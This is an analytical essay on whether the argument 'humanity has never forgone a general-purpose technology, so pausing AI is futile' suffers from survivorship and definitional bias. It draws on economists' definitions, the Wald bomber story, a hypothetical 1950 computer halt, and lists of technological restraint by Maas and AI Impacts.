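# Has a general-purpose technology ever been forgone? Survivorship and definitional bias in an argument against pausing AI

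## State the claim precisely

Some people argue that nobody can stop artificial intelligence (AI) because humanity has never turned down a technology of this kind. They say that nobody gave up steam power, electricity or computing, so nobody will give up AI, and pausing its development would be wasted effort. Whether their claim about the past is a plain report of history depends on what its main words mean and on how a technology gets into the historical record.

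A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Steam power, electricity and computing are examples. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) describes such a technology more briefly as one that "has many uses and increases productivity throughout the economy". The article links steam, electricity, and information and communications technology to the first, second and third industrial revolutions.

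### Forgoing, pausing, regulating, abandoning

Forgoing a technology means deciding not to develop or use it, even though it works, and keeping to that decision indefinitely. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas uses "restraint" for nearly the same thing and distinguishes it from delay. He classifies the Tokugawa shogunate's ban on firearms in Japan as a delay, even though it lasted 250 years.

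A pause stops work for a limited time or until some condition is met. Several current proposals about AI take this form. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers pauses of different lengths and says that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, defends a conditional pause, in which artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the smartest humans in essentially every domain) is not built until people are confident that building it is a good idea. If the condition is never met, the pause becomes a case of forgoing the technology, even though no one chose that outcome.

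Regulation lets a technology continue under rules. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book against building superintelligence, lists many American examples, from new drugs and nuclear power to licences for hair stylists. The site calls for a ban on research into more advanced AI, but the ban could leave today's chatbots and self-driving cars in service. So a single policy can halt one line of development and regulate the rest.

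Engineers and governments also abandon technologies that do not work, cost too much or lose to something better. These cases are not evidence about whether people can refuse a technology that works, but they are hard to separate from cases that are. Maas attributes the abandonment of nuclear-powered aircraft to both cost and worries about risk. He also warns that when a state rejects a technology because of its dangers, later observers tend to assume it was never viable.

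### Survivorship bias and definitional bias

Survivorship bias is the error of studying only the cases that lasted, when those that ended early have dropped out of the record. The usual illustration is a popular story from the Second World War, in which American officers saw that bombers returning from combat had most of their holes in the fuselage and few near the engines, and planned to armour the fuselage. In the story, the statistician Abraham Wald told them to protect the engines instead, because planes hit there had not come home.

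The mathematician Bill Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, checked this against the documents and found very little evidence for the best parts of it. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice to the military. But the core of the story holds up. W. Allen Wallis, who worked in the same wartime research group, later wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes. According to Wallis, Wald had good evidence that hits fell evenly over the aircraft and concluded the opposite.

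Casselman, following Wald, works through an example that shows roughly how large the error can be. Of 400 planes on a mission, 380 return, 320 of them untouched and 60 with between one and five hits. In a study of only the returning planes, all 60 that were hit survived. If enemy fire brought down the other 20, as Wald assumed, then 80 planes were hit and 60 of them survived. If every hit is equally dangerous, these figures imply a chance of about 85 per cent of surviving any one hit, whereas the returning planes alone would have suggested 100 per cent.

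Wald could make this correction because he knew how many planes had taken off. Nobody has a comparable count for technologies. A device stopped at the sketch or prototype stage may have left a few pages in an archive, or nothing. Maas, who collected dozens of cases of delay and abandonment, says his survey may be an underestimate because it covers only publicly documented cases.

Definitional bias is a separate fault, and better archives would not fix it. It arises when someone defines a class so that counterexamples to a claim cannot belong to it. Suppose we define a bestseller as a book that has sold a million copies. Then no publisher has ever suppressed a bestseller before publication, and no search of publishers' files could find a case, because a suppressed manuscript has no sales. The claim is true, but it is not evidence of how often publishers suppress books that would have become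 bestsellers.

Something similar may be true of technologies. Early steam engines pumped water out of mines. If every government had permanently stopped their development at that point, historians would know them as a kind of mine pump, and it would still be correct to say that humanity had never forgone a general-purpose technology. The remedy for survivorship bias is to look harder for the lost cases, but when the definition excludes those cases, one has to change it before looking.

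### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Humanity has never forgone a general-purpose technology.
2. AI is a general-purpose technology.
3. So humanity will not forgo AI.
4. So attempts to pause AI are futile.

The opening premise generalises about the past, so it is only as reliable as the historical record behind it. Survivorship bias and definitional bias are both directly relevant to it.

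The premise that AI is a general-purpose technology is partly a forecast. The IMF article calls AI a "likely" general-purpose technology, and adds that the full effects of such technologies take time and require the economy to reorganise around them. AI is classed as one partly because of what people expect it to do, whereas steam is classed as one because of what it did. The term must mean the same thing in both premises. If promise is enough to qualify, then technologies that showed similar promise before somebody stopped them also qualify, and anyone claiming that humanity has never forgone a general-purpose technology must first look for them. If a technology needs a completed record of wide use to qualify, the historical premise is much easier to defend, but it is less clear that AI qualifies.

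The step to the third line is inductive, so even a perfect record does not guarantee what will happen in the next case. How strongly it supports a prediction depends on how many past cases there are, how independent they are of one another and how closely AI resembles them. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the writer Michael Bhaskar cite a study that found only twenty-four general-purpose technologies in all of human history.

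The argument as it stands fails at the last step, which replaces "forgone" with "paused". A technology that is bound to arrive eventually may still be open to delay. The fourth line follows only with a further premise, something like "people cannot usefully pause what they cannot permanently renounce", and nothing in the first three lines supports it. If any agreement to hold back a technology had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years and about a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting fifty. History would then contain hardly any technologies that people had given up for good, but a five-year pause would still be more likely than not to hold.

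A defender can reply that pauses and renunciations fail for the same reason: whoever goes ahead anyway gains an advantage over those who hold back. That may well be right, but it is a claim about short-term incentives, and the evidence for it would have to come from attempts at temporary restraint, not from a list of technologies that nobody renounced for ever. The second premise is also broader than many proposals. It concerns AI as a whole, including systems already in use, whereas those proposals would halt only the development of more capable ones.

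### Who makes the argument

*The Coming Wave* comes close to stating the version about general-purpose technologies outright. Suleyman and Bhaskar review past efforts at what they call containment, including the moratoriums on biological and chemical weapons, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, and the Paris Agreement on climate. They conclude that none of these amounts to "the full-scale arresting of a wave of general-purpose technology". They infer that containing AI appears impossible today, and they think moratoriums are unlikely given AI's commercial and strategic value. But they do not treat this inference as settled. In the opening chapter Suleyman hopes he is wrong, and a later chapter is titled "Containment Must Be Possible" (Suleyman and Bhaskar).

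The book's wording illustrates the definitional problem. Its glossary defines a wave as the global diffusion of a generation of technology built around a new general-purpose technology. By that definition, a technology stopped before it spreads was never a wave, so only the far harder task of halting worldwide diffusion already under way would count as stopping one. The claim also judges resistance over a long time scale. A summary of the book in the P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment* lists resistance that failed "in the long run": to the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle, and to foreign technology under the Tokugawa shoguns and the Qianlong emperor of China. Failure in the long run is a weak objection to a proposal to wait five years.

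Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the fullest recent statement of a closely related argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They published the essay in October 2025 on the website of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and it ends with a recruitment notice. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses, and they think humanity discovers this order but does not choose it.

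Part of their evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on 14 February 1876. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. They also cite similarities between societies that developed in isolation. The Aztecs had been separated from the Old World for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés met them in 1519, yet they had irrigated farming, cities on rectangular grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army.

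Simultaneous inventions are good evidence that no single inventor matters very much. If Hall had become a lawyer, the world would still have got its aluminium from Héroult. They are weaker evidence about a joint decision to stop, because nobody was trying to stop either man, and every example on the list is an invention that went ahead. If two engineers had invented the same device in the same year and both their governments had banned it, the case would probably not be on the list.

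The failed restrictions in the essay are more relevant, but none of the governments involved was trying to forgo the technology. Catholic monarchies in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries licensed and censored printing because they wanted to control what was printed, and Protestantism grew anyway. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century to keep the machines for itself, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States government wanted encryption that it could read, so it classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device with built-in government access. The policy collapsed within five years. These cases show how badly one government can fail to control other people's use of a technology.

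Barnett and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion than people sometimes draw from this history. They argue that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and they give separate answers for nuclear power and human cloning, where restraint seems to have worked. They do not put the claim in terms of general-purpose technologies, which are a different class, since a general-purpose technology can take decades to produce large benefits and a weapon can give an overwhelming advantage but have few other uses. They accept that delay and regulation may be possible, but they think humans cannot forgo such a technology entirely, which is the third line of the argument and not the fourth.

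Some opponents of restraint argue that a pause would do harm, rather than that AI is inevitable. The economist Robin Hanson, in *this time is always different*, holds that people who feared catastrophe "have often successfully blocked big changes", at least in some large region for a time, and that those regions have on average done badly as a result. A forum post, *ai risks are not fundamentally unique*, likens a pause in AI now to a pause in electricity in 1880, which would have threatened progress in most other technologies. These arguments matter only if a pause could take hold. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which supports a halt, concedes that no past case is a perfect analogy, because the technologies in question often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful well before progress would have to stop.

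### Three wordings

So the claim can mean several things, and one more term helps distinguish them. A candidate is a technology that informed people at the time had reason to think could become general-purpose, whatever happened to it later.

- The strong wording: nobody can forgo a candidate, so AI will arrive whatever people decide, and attempts to pause it are futile. One clear case of a forgone candidate would refute the part about forgoing. The part about pausing needs evidence of its own.
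- The moderate wording: people have rarely or never forgone a candidate that offered large and early advantages, so a permanent renunciation of AI is unlikely, though delay may be possible. This is close to the position of Barnett and colleagues. A single counterexample would only dent it, and what counts is how many such candidates there were and how many of them ended by decision.
- The weak wording: no society has given up a technology that already ran through most of its economy, so anyone who wants to give up AI lacks a precedent on that scale. A counterexample is at least conceivable here, since a society could renounce a technology after it had spread, but a candidate that somebody stopped early cannot count for or against it.

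## Fix what counts as general-purpose

The strong and moderate wordings concern candidates, while the weak one concerns technologies already used throughout most of an economy. Applying any of them requires knowing what makes a technology general-purpose and when it becomes so. Economists have answered these questions in several ways, but mostly to explain economic growth, so their definitions may be poorly suited to finding out whether a society can refuse a technology.

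### The economists' definitions

The term seems to have started with Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies* (1992). They identified three features of such technologies, and the electric motor has all of them.

Pervasiveness means many sectors use the technology as an input. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of installed horsepower in the United States at the turn of the twentieth century and more than 80 per cent by 1930.

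Potential for improvement means that the technology keeps getting better or cheaper. Over those three decades, the price of electric power fell steadily and motors became more efficient, so switching from steam became worthwhile for more industries.

The third feature, innovational complementarities, means that advances in the technology make it more profitable for its users to invent things, and their inventions make it more profitable to improve the technology. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned shafts and belts, and managers had to group machines near it according to how much power each one needed. Once each machine had its own motor, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how slowly this happened. Many firms at first just added electric motors to their existing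 equipment. When they built new plants in the 1920s, they could redesign the whole factory, using lighter single-storey buildings and altering one department without stopping the others. Productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, which David and Wright attribute partly to electrification and partly to changes in the labour market.

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, give a longer list. On their account a general-purpose technology has six characteristics:

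1. It develops along with a cluster of supporting technologies. Engineers use computers to design chips, for instance, and the chips go into better computers.
2. It makes possible a great many inventions that are not part of it, as electricity did for the electronic computer and the computer did for the internet.
3. Some of those inventions change the structure of the economy, and often of politics and society as well.
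4. It has no close substitutes. In many or most of its applications nothing else would do the job, and without it the whole system would fail.
5. It has a wide array of applications. These may be many different uses, as with electricity, or one broad use that most of the economy needs, as with railways.
6. It begins in a crude form, often with a narrow range of uses, and grows more complex.

Bekar and colleagues also shorten the list to a definition that keeps only wide use, continuing improvement and the inventions that follow in other sectors. They offer a narrower version that requires many uses and would exclude the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship, but they prefer the broader one.

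Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, instead define the class by its results. It consists of new methods of producing and inventing that are "important enough to have a protracted aggregate impact", meaning a long-lasting effect on the whole economy. Bekar and colleagues object that this settles by definition whether general-purpose technologies always have such an effect, which economists ought to investigate. They point to the laser, which has all six characteristics. Astronomers, shops and hospitals all use it, and it has made many other inventions possible, but it fitted into the existing economy without great disruption. A strict test of aggregate impact might even disqualify electricity. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany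 and Japan in the early twentieth century and found no generalised productivity boost from the spread of electric power.

### Which criteria an observer could check early

To know whether people have ever refused a general-purpose technology, we need criteria that apply before the technology has spread, but most published criteria apply only afterward.

| Criterion | Who uses it | Could an observer check it before wide adoption? |
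|---|---|---|
| Use across many sectors | Bresnahan and Trajtenberg; Bekar and colleagues | No. An observer can imagine uses but has few actual ones to count. |
| Continuing improvement from a crude start | Bresnahan and Trajtenberg; Bekar and colleagues | Partly. Early progress is visible, but nobody knows how long it will last. |
| A supporting cluster of technologies | Bekar and colleagues | Largely, though the cluster may still be small. |
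| Further inventions by users | Bresnahan and Trajtenberg; Bekar and colleagues | Partly. The first few may appear early, and most come later. |
| Changes to the structure of economy and society | Bekar and colleagues | No. |
| No close substitutes | Bekar and colleagues | Rarely. Early uses tend to be jobs that something else already does. |
| Protracted aggregate impact | Jovanovic and Rousseau | No. It can take decades to appear, and economists may still dispute it. |

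A supporting cluster and early improvement are the easiest features to see, but plenty of inventions that came to nothing had both. A general-purpose technology differs from one that merely looks promising mostly in what happens after people adopt it. According to the IMF article, the sectors that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much. *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023) says that such a technology looks narrow and specialised at first and turns out to be fundamental.

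Newer definitions have kept this feature. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) lists wide adoption as its first condition for a general-purpose technology. *General Purpose Technologies as an Emergent Property* (Korzinov and Savin, 2018) goes further and treats the whole question of how such technologies emerge as one of adoption. This is sensible for an economist studying growth, since a technology does not raise incomes unless people use it.

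### How the definition produces a count of zero

Two terms make the difficulty easier to state. A technology's realised generality is the range of uses it has in fact acquired. Its potential generality is the range it could have if people developed and adopted it. Suppose that membership of the class requires realised generality, as most of the definitions above do. Then:

1. A technology is general-purpose only if people have come to use it across most of the economy.
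2. No technology starts out that way. It takes years of development and adoption.
3. To forgo a technology early is to stop its development or adoption before that point, and to hold to the decision.
4. So a technology that people forgo early never comes into use across most of the economy.
5. So no technology that people forgo early is general-purpose.

The conclusion follows whatever governments, firms and inventors have done. Suppose that in one history nobody ever managed to stop a promising technology, and in another governments stopped nine out of every ten before they spread. Historians in either world would count zero general-purpose technologies forgone early, so that count gives no reason to think one history more likely than the other.

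Bekar and colleagues found the same fault in the definition by aggregate impact. They took productivity effects out of the definition so that economists could ask whether such effects always follow. But they kept the requirement of wide use, which excludes any technology that people stopped before it spread. This exclusion is harmless in a theory of growth, but it makes an argument about whether people can stop technologies circular.

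The third step applies only to technologies given up early. A society could give up electricity after a century of using it, and that would count as forgoing a general-purpose technology under any of these definitions. If no society has given one up that late, that is a real observation and supports the weak wording. Proposals to halt only the development of more capable AI are harder to class as early or late.

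Whether a technology counts as general-purpose can depend on when it is assessed, as AI shows. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) checked AI against the usual criteria and concluded that calling it a general-purpose technology was "premature" and might turn out to be wrong. Part of their objection was that AI is closer to a growing infrastructure than to an individual technology. If governments had permanently halted AI that year, anyone who accepted this conclusion would have had no grounds for counting AI as a forgone general-purpose technology.

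### The computer halted in 1950

Bekar and colleagues write that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, and that people can argue about when it became one. Suppose the leading governments had agreed in 1950 to stop building computers and had never resumed. How would economists classify the computer now?

A computer that had stayed as it was in 1950 would not be general-purpose by Bekar and colleagues' account. It would fail Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's test of pervasiveness, and it would have had no protracted effect on the economy. Even a much later halt might have had the same result. Jovanovic and Rousseau date a technology's era from when it reaches 1 per cent diffusion in the median sector. By that measure the era of information technology began in 1971, although a mainframe had predicted the winner of the 1952 American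 presidential election. As late as 1975, computers and software made up more than 5 per cent of the capital stock in only about six of the 62 sectors they studied, and some sectors adopted them in earnest only after 1985. Electricity's era began in 1894 by the same measure, twelve years after the first large central power station opened in New York.

If computer development had stopped in the 1940s, reference books would describe the computer as an electronic calculating machine that went out of use, much as they would describe the steam engine as a mine pump if its development had stopped early.

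It would have been hard for anyone in that world to tell what they had lost. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg think each of their examples has a generic function at its core (continuous rotary motion for steam engines and electric motors, binary logic for electronics), and it was not obvious beforehand how widely either function would apply. Sewing, polishing and cutting did not look like jobs for a rotating shaft. When engineers invented the integrated circuit, people already thought of accounting as a kind of computing, but hardly anyone would have said the same of mixing fuel and air in a car engine.

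The computer became general-purpose largely because circuits became cheap. Replacing a mechanical part with digital logic often takes far more steps than the mechanism, so it is economical only when circuits are very cheap. The price of a kilobit of computer memory fell from over four dollars in the early 1970s to less than one cent by the early 1990s, partly because manufacturers learned from producing standard circuits in enormous numbers. A permanent halt in 1950 would have prevented this fall in price, and therefore many of the uses that made the computer general-purpose.

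Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, explains why foresight of this kind is scarce. Inventors usually know what they can make themselves. They know much less about what people in other industries need or could invent, which he calls entrepreneurial knowledge, and the future uses of a general technology depend on exactly that. In his model an inventor is deciding whether to create an invention A, which would be more valuable in combination with another invention, B. The expected gain is

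V(A) − r + k × λ × V(A,B)

where V(A) is the value of A alone, r is the cost of inventing it, V(A,B) is the extra value of the combination and λ is the inventor's share of that extra value. The remaining term, k, is the probability the inventor gives to finding B and its working well with A. Once somebody has invented B and put it on the market, k rises to a higher value, K.

Suppose, for illustration, that an application A is worth 8 by itself and costs 10 to develop, and that the inventor's share of its combined value with a general technology B is 20. If B exists only as an idea, k might be 5 per cent. The expected gain is then 8 − 10 + 1, a loss of 1, and nobody invents the application. If B is on sale and K is 50 per cent, the expected gain is 8 − 10 + 10, or 8. Each new application then shows other people what B can do. If a government stops B before it reaches the market, the applications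 do not appear, and neither does most of the evidence that they were possible.

### Defining the class by potential

A defender of the claim can avoid this difficulty by counting any technology that had the potential to become general-purpose, even if people stopped it early.

Some of the literature already leans this way. David and Wright quote four earlier criteria from Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw, including scope for improvement, potential for use in a wide variety of products and processes, and complementarities with existing or potential technologies. In their later paper with the six characteristics, Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw say that many technologies have the potential to become general-purpose and that some are easy to recognise early. They give biotechnology and nanotechnology as examples, citing books from 1996 and 1997 that described the potential of each.

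They name three things that decide whether a technology fulfils that potential: its internal nature, how strongly it interacts with other technologies, and how efficiently it does its job. Hydrogen fuel cells, which generate electricity from hydrogen, had many of the right characteristics in their view, but nobody had managed to make them efficient enough to spread through the economy. Potential general-purpose technologies can also fail in formal models. In a 2003 model by van Zon, Fortune and Kronenberg, one fails if inventors do not develop enough supporting components for it. In a 2011 model by Carlaw and Lipsey, one fails if it does not meet a test of expected efficiency and no sector adopts it.

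If the class includes technologies that failed, it can also include ones that were refused, so "a forgone potential general-purpose technology" is no longer a contradiction. A historian could then find out whether the count is zero. The objection therefore shows that the bias is not total, but some remains, because a historian still has to recognise the potential of a technology that never fulfilled it.

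It can be hard to recognise a general-purpose technology in advance. Bekar and colleagues say it was a surprise when the computer and the internet became general-purpose, since their inventors had specific uses in mind. They also criticise the first growth models of general-purpose technologies for assuming that everyone recognises one when it arrives. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb concede that economic models help to explain a general-purpose technology's adoption once somebody has identified it, but give little insight into when the next one will come. DeSantis (2024) says in *Is AI a General Purpose Technology?* that much of the research has been done after the fact. His dissertation tries to assess AI without waiting for hindsight, using counts of start-ups, patents and national strategies, among other measures. So a search for technologies whose promise was plain at the time will find those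 like biotechnology but may miss those like the computer.

Maas's warning that rejected technologies later look unviable applies here too. In the 2003 model, a technology fails when too few people build the components that support it. A ban, the fear of one, or a public campaign that frightened off investors would also leave too few people building them.

A partial bias hides some cases but not all. Suppose governments had stopped ten technologies that could have become general-purpose. Informed people recognised the potential of five at the time, but later writers attributed the failure of two of those five to poor performance. A careful historian would find the other three. If only technologies that had become general-purpose counted, the same historian would find none, however carefully they looked.

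Critics of the claim can make the opposite error by counting every cancelled project as a counterexample. Hydrogen fuel cells fell short without being banned. If a government had banned them at the height of the enthusiasm, people might now cite them as a general-purpose technology that humanity gave up, and they would probably be wrong. Enthusiasts see wide uses for many technologies. A stopped candidate is therefore evidence that people can refuse a technology that looks promising, but how much it shows about refusing a general-purpose technology depends on how likely it was to become one.

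### Whether the class holds together

All this assumes that general-purpose technologies form a class worth generalising about, which the economic historian Alexander Field doubts. He points out that a single-purpose invention such as the cotton gin can have very large economic effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses but hardly any effect on productivity. He also asks whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to treat their histories as one pattern. He thinks theorists have got some of the history wrong, too. In his view, the critical invention for commercial electric power was the steam turbine, not the dynamo, which engineers had been developing for decades.

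Bekar and colleagues reply that nothing in the theory stops other inventions from having large effects. They rule out the felt-tipped pen because it has many close substitutes. On the history, they say a general-purpose technology is an evolving body of knowledge about how to do something, so no single machine or date can represent it. They accept that technologies lie on a continuum from the very specific to the very general. But economists find the categories of monopoly and perfect competition useful even though the number of firms in real industries varies continuously.

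This seems an adequate defence of the concept in growth theory, though the measurement problem remains. Petralia (2018) finds no clear consensus on how to identify general-purpose technologies, and Jovanovic and Rousseau say that most technologies have the usual three features to some extent, so that general-purpose technologies can differ from the rest only in degree. The defence also gives less support to the argument about AI, because a category can be useful for modelling growth without being useful for predicting what governments can prevent. The six characteristics do not include how many countries could build a technology, how easily an inspector could detect it, or how soon its owners would profit from it. If these factors decide whether restraint succeeds, steam and AI could share all six characteristics and still differ in how easily governments could prevent them.

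The criterion that does bear on restraint is the absence of close substitutes, and economists disagree about it. Bekar and colleagues defend it with a thought experiment in which electricity disappears and everybody uses the next best thing. Semaphore and a fast postal service could imperfectly replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the internet or the electron microscope. Cave and colleagues answer that almost any technology on the usual lists has substitutes, even if they do some of the work less well. Electricity, which everyone accepts as general-purpose, competed hard with gas for British households in the 1930s. Cave and colleagues drop the criterion and keep scope for improvement, variety of uses and several kinds of complementarity.

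The two sides may have different uses of electricity in mind. Gas could compete with electricity for cooking and heating but could not have run a computer. A technology becomes irreplaceable gradually, as people invent things that need it. Early uses of electricity included lighting, where it replaced gas, and powering small motors and streetcars. People had other ways to do all of these, so an observer who applied the substitutes test at that stage would have concluded that electricity was not general-purpose.

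This criterion is awkward for the argument about AI because it can exclude a technology simply because somebody stopped it early. Bekar and colleagues say that one can prove a technology is general-purpose by showing that it has the six characteristics, but that one usually cannot prove the opposite, since further research might turn up something new. They make an exception for technologies with few enough uses to list in full. They exclude the felt-tipped pen, for example, by going through its uses and showing that each has a close substitute. But a technology that was stopped early also has a short, complete list of uses. If the computer had been halted in 1950, the same test would exclude it, with human clerks and mechanical calculators as its substitutes.

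The other effect concerns technologies that have already spread. If a technology qualifies only when most of what depends on it would fail without it, the class contains only technologies that would be extremely hard to give up. Late renunciation is still possible, but these are the cases in which it is least likely. Under this criterion, a record with no late renunciations is some evidence of how people treat technologies they cannot do without, but weaker evidence of how they treat technologies that are merely in wide use. It is better to leave the criterion out when testing the claim, as the short definition does.

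Published lists differ greatly in what they count as a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues quote Cantner and Vannuccini, who say that some scholars recognise only two or three since the industrial revolution (steam, electrification and, with more dispute, information technology), while others accept many more. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought that every period had a handful. Suleyman and Bhaskar cite a count of twenty-four for the whole of human history, which is at the high end. The Wikipedia article *General purpose technology* also reports Vernon Ruttan's list of six that owed much to military procurement, including nuclear energy.

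David and Wright worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand", and suggest that some technologies listed as general-purpose are parts of deeper breakthroughs. Mokyr (2006), reviewing the book in which Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar set out their theory, complains that readers have to decide how many complementary techniques a technology needs to qualify. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar list ships because ships can carry almost anything, but they leave out the screw, although almost every mechanical construction needs one.

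Supporters of the claim that humanity has never forgone a general-purpose technology can cite more cases only by lowering the standard for what counts as one, and a lower standard should also admit more of the technologies that somebody stopped. If the laser counts despite its modest effect on the economy as a whole, then a stopped technology that promised to be about as useful should count as a possible counterexample. Someone who counts only steam, electricity and computing can fairly demand much greater promise from any proposed counterexample, but is then predicting the future of AI from three cases.

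## List candidates without hindsight

To test the claim fairly, a historian needs a list of candidates that includes technologies hardly anybody now remembers. Listing only the famous technologies of each period will miss these, and searching for abandoned technologies may turn up projects that would never have worked.

### How stopped technologies disappear

Some forgone technologies leave no documents. *Technically Lost*, an essay on vanished technical knowledge, quotes a list of destroyed collections that includes the library of Alexandria and two great Polish collections lost in 1944. Technologies of the industrial era probably vanish from the record in more ordinary ways, such as when a bankrupt firm throws out its files or a defence ministry keeps them secret. An engineer who dropped an idea after one discouraging talk with a regulator may never have written it down.

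Others are now little known. Maas points out in his Verfassungsblog essay that people remember new weapons and the failures of arms control much better than proposals that nobody built. So anyone who argues from general knowledge will think of many failures of restraint and few successes. Academic research makes this worse. *Technologies in Decline*, a collection of studies of how technologies end, describes an "innovation bias" in a field that has concentrated on how they rise.

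A stopped technology can also be wrongly recorded as one that could never have worked, which is the mistake Maas warns about. The argument is that the state would have raced to build the technology if it were viable, so the state must have seen that it wasn't. This assumes what the claim about general-purpose technologies is supposed to establish. If nobody ever refuses a workable technology, then every refused technology must have been unworkable, and no case could count as a counterexample.

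Historians can repair some of this damage by investigating cases that survive only as footnotes and by checking verdicts of "never viable" against the test reports, but they cannot recover a case that left no records. A project cancelled after a prototype and a public quarrel also leaves far more paper than one cancelled at the proposal stage. This may be why so many of the examples in Maas's essay are state weapons projects, which were expensive and controversial. Few of them promised uses across a whole economy.

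### Two lists of restraint

Maas has compiled what he describes as a preliminary longlist of about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which he says need much more investigation. He includes an assessment, which he calls subjective, of how strong the restraint was and how well each case transfers to advanced AI.

The delays in Maas's essay have many different causes. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had noticed the opportunity. Inventors in England left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other projects stalled because officials were fighting one another, or because earlier choices had drawn money and attention elsewhere. Maas accepts that some decision-makers stopped a project because they thought it unworkable,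 redundant or too expensive. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaties, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". So the figure of 160 is not a count of technologies that people decided to forgo.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, keeps a narrower list. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects cases in which somebody seemingly had a large incentive to pursue a technology and did not. The main part of the list covers what the group calls resisted technological temptations, where the actor held back out of concern about harms that would mostly fall on others, or about ethics. The group has investigated three:

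- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention in the climate, which it values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. It attributes the restraint to scientists and environmental groups, whose opposition has inhibited the necessary experiments.
- Nuclear power in some countries, at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Here it cites political decisions, accidents that served as warnings, and local opposition that grew into national movements.
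- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately expose volunteers to a disease. It estimates that these could have been worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic, and it attributes their absence to the incentives of the boards that review medical research.

The page lists eleven more plausible cases that the group has not investigated, from airships to the genetic engineering of humans. A separate list includes other failures to pursue a technology, such as the "AI winters", when funding for AI research fell sharply.

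These estimates measure how much money or how many lives a technology might have been worth, not how general it could have been. Challenge trials test vaccines, and geoengineering has essentially one purpose, however valuable. Of the three, only nuclear power is an obvious candidate. The list is better evidence that people sometimes hold back from a technology despite large incentives than that they have forgone a general-purpose one.

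### The bias in looking for restraint

Maas and AI Impacts both set out to find cases of restraint. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, its researchers look for possible cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, then choose a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but it cannot show how often, because nobody collects the technologies that went ahead. If all 160 of Maas's cases were genuine, the rate of restraint would be 80 per cent if there had been 200 technologies to restrain, and 1 per cent if there had been 16,000.

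Another problem is that people who want money for a project have good reason to exaggerate how transformative it will be, and if nobody builds it, the exaggeration is never corrected. *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) cites published claims that blockchain, nanotechnology, 3D printing, cloud computing, machine learning and the internet of things are general-purpose technologies. According to the paper, such claims generally rest on widespread interest and ignore the other criteria.

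Expert selections go wrong too. Genetic Literacy Project's *Breakthrough disruptive technology 'flops'* (2026) discusses disappointments from *MIT Technology Review*'s lists of breakthroughs. One was "social TV" (2010), which would have let friends in different places chat while watching the same live programme. Another was an app store for DNA (2016). If a regulator had banned social TV in 2010, people might now mistake it for a great loss, as they might have with hydrogen fuel cells.

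People may also have abandoned many of the technologies on a list of restraint because they cost too much or did not work well enough. Early electric cars are a disputed example. Maas writes that they had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and liked the idea of touring in them. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that this explanation needs too many steps to be likely, and that petrol cars won because batteries could not compete until recently, citing a graph in which the energy density of batteries rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020. Another commenter answered that the causes are hard to separate, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and needed no hand crank. The commenter added that if buyers had cared more about pollution, there might have been more investment and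 better cars.

The battery explanation seems stronger, though a graph that begins in 1990 is poor evidence about 1905. The last commenter's point applies to other cases too, because a loss of funding can cause the poor performance that later seems to explain the loss. Even if Maas is right about masculinity, nobody decided that society should do without electric cars. Individual buyers chose something else, and electric cars later came back, so the technology was at most delayed, not forgone.

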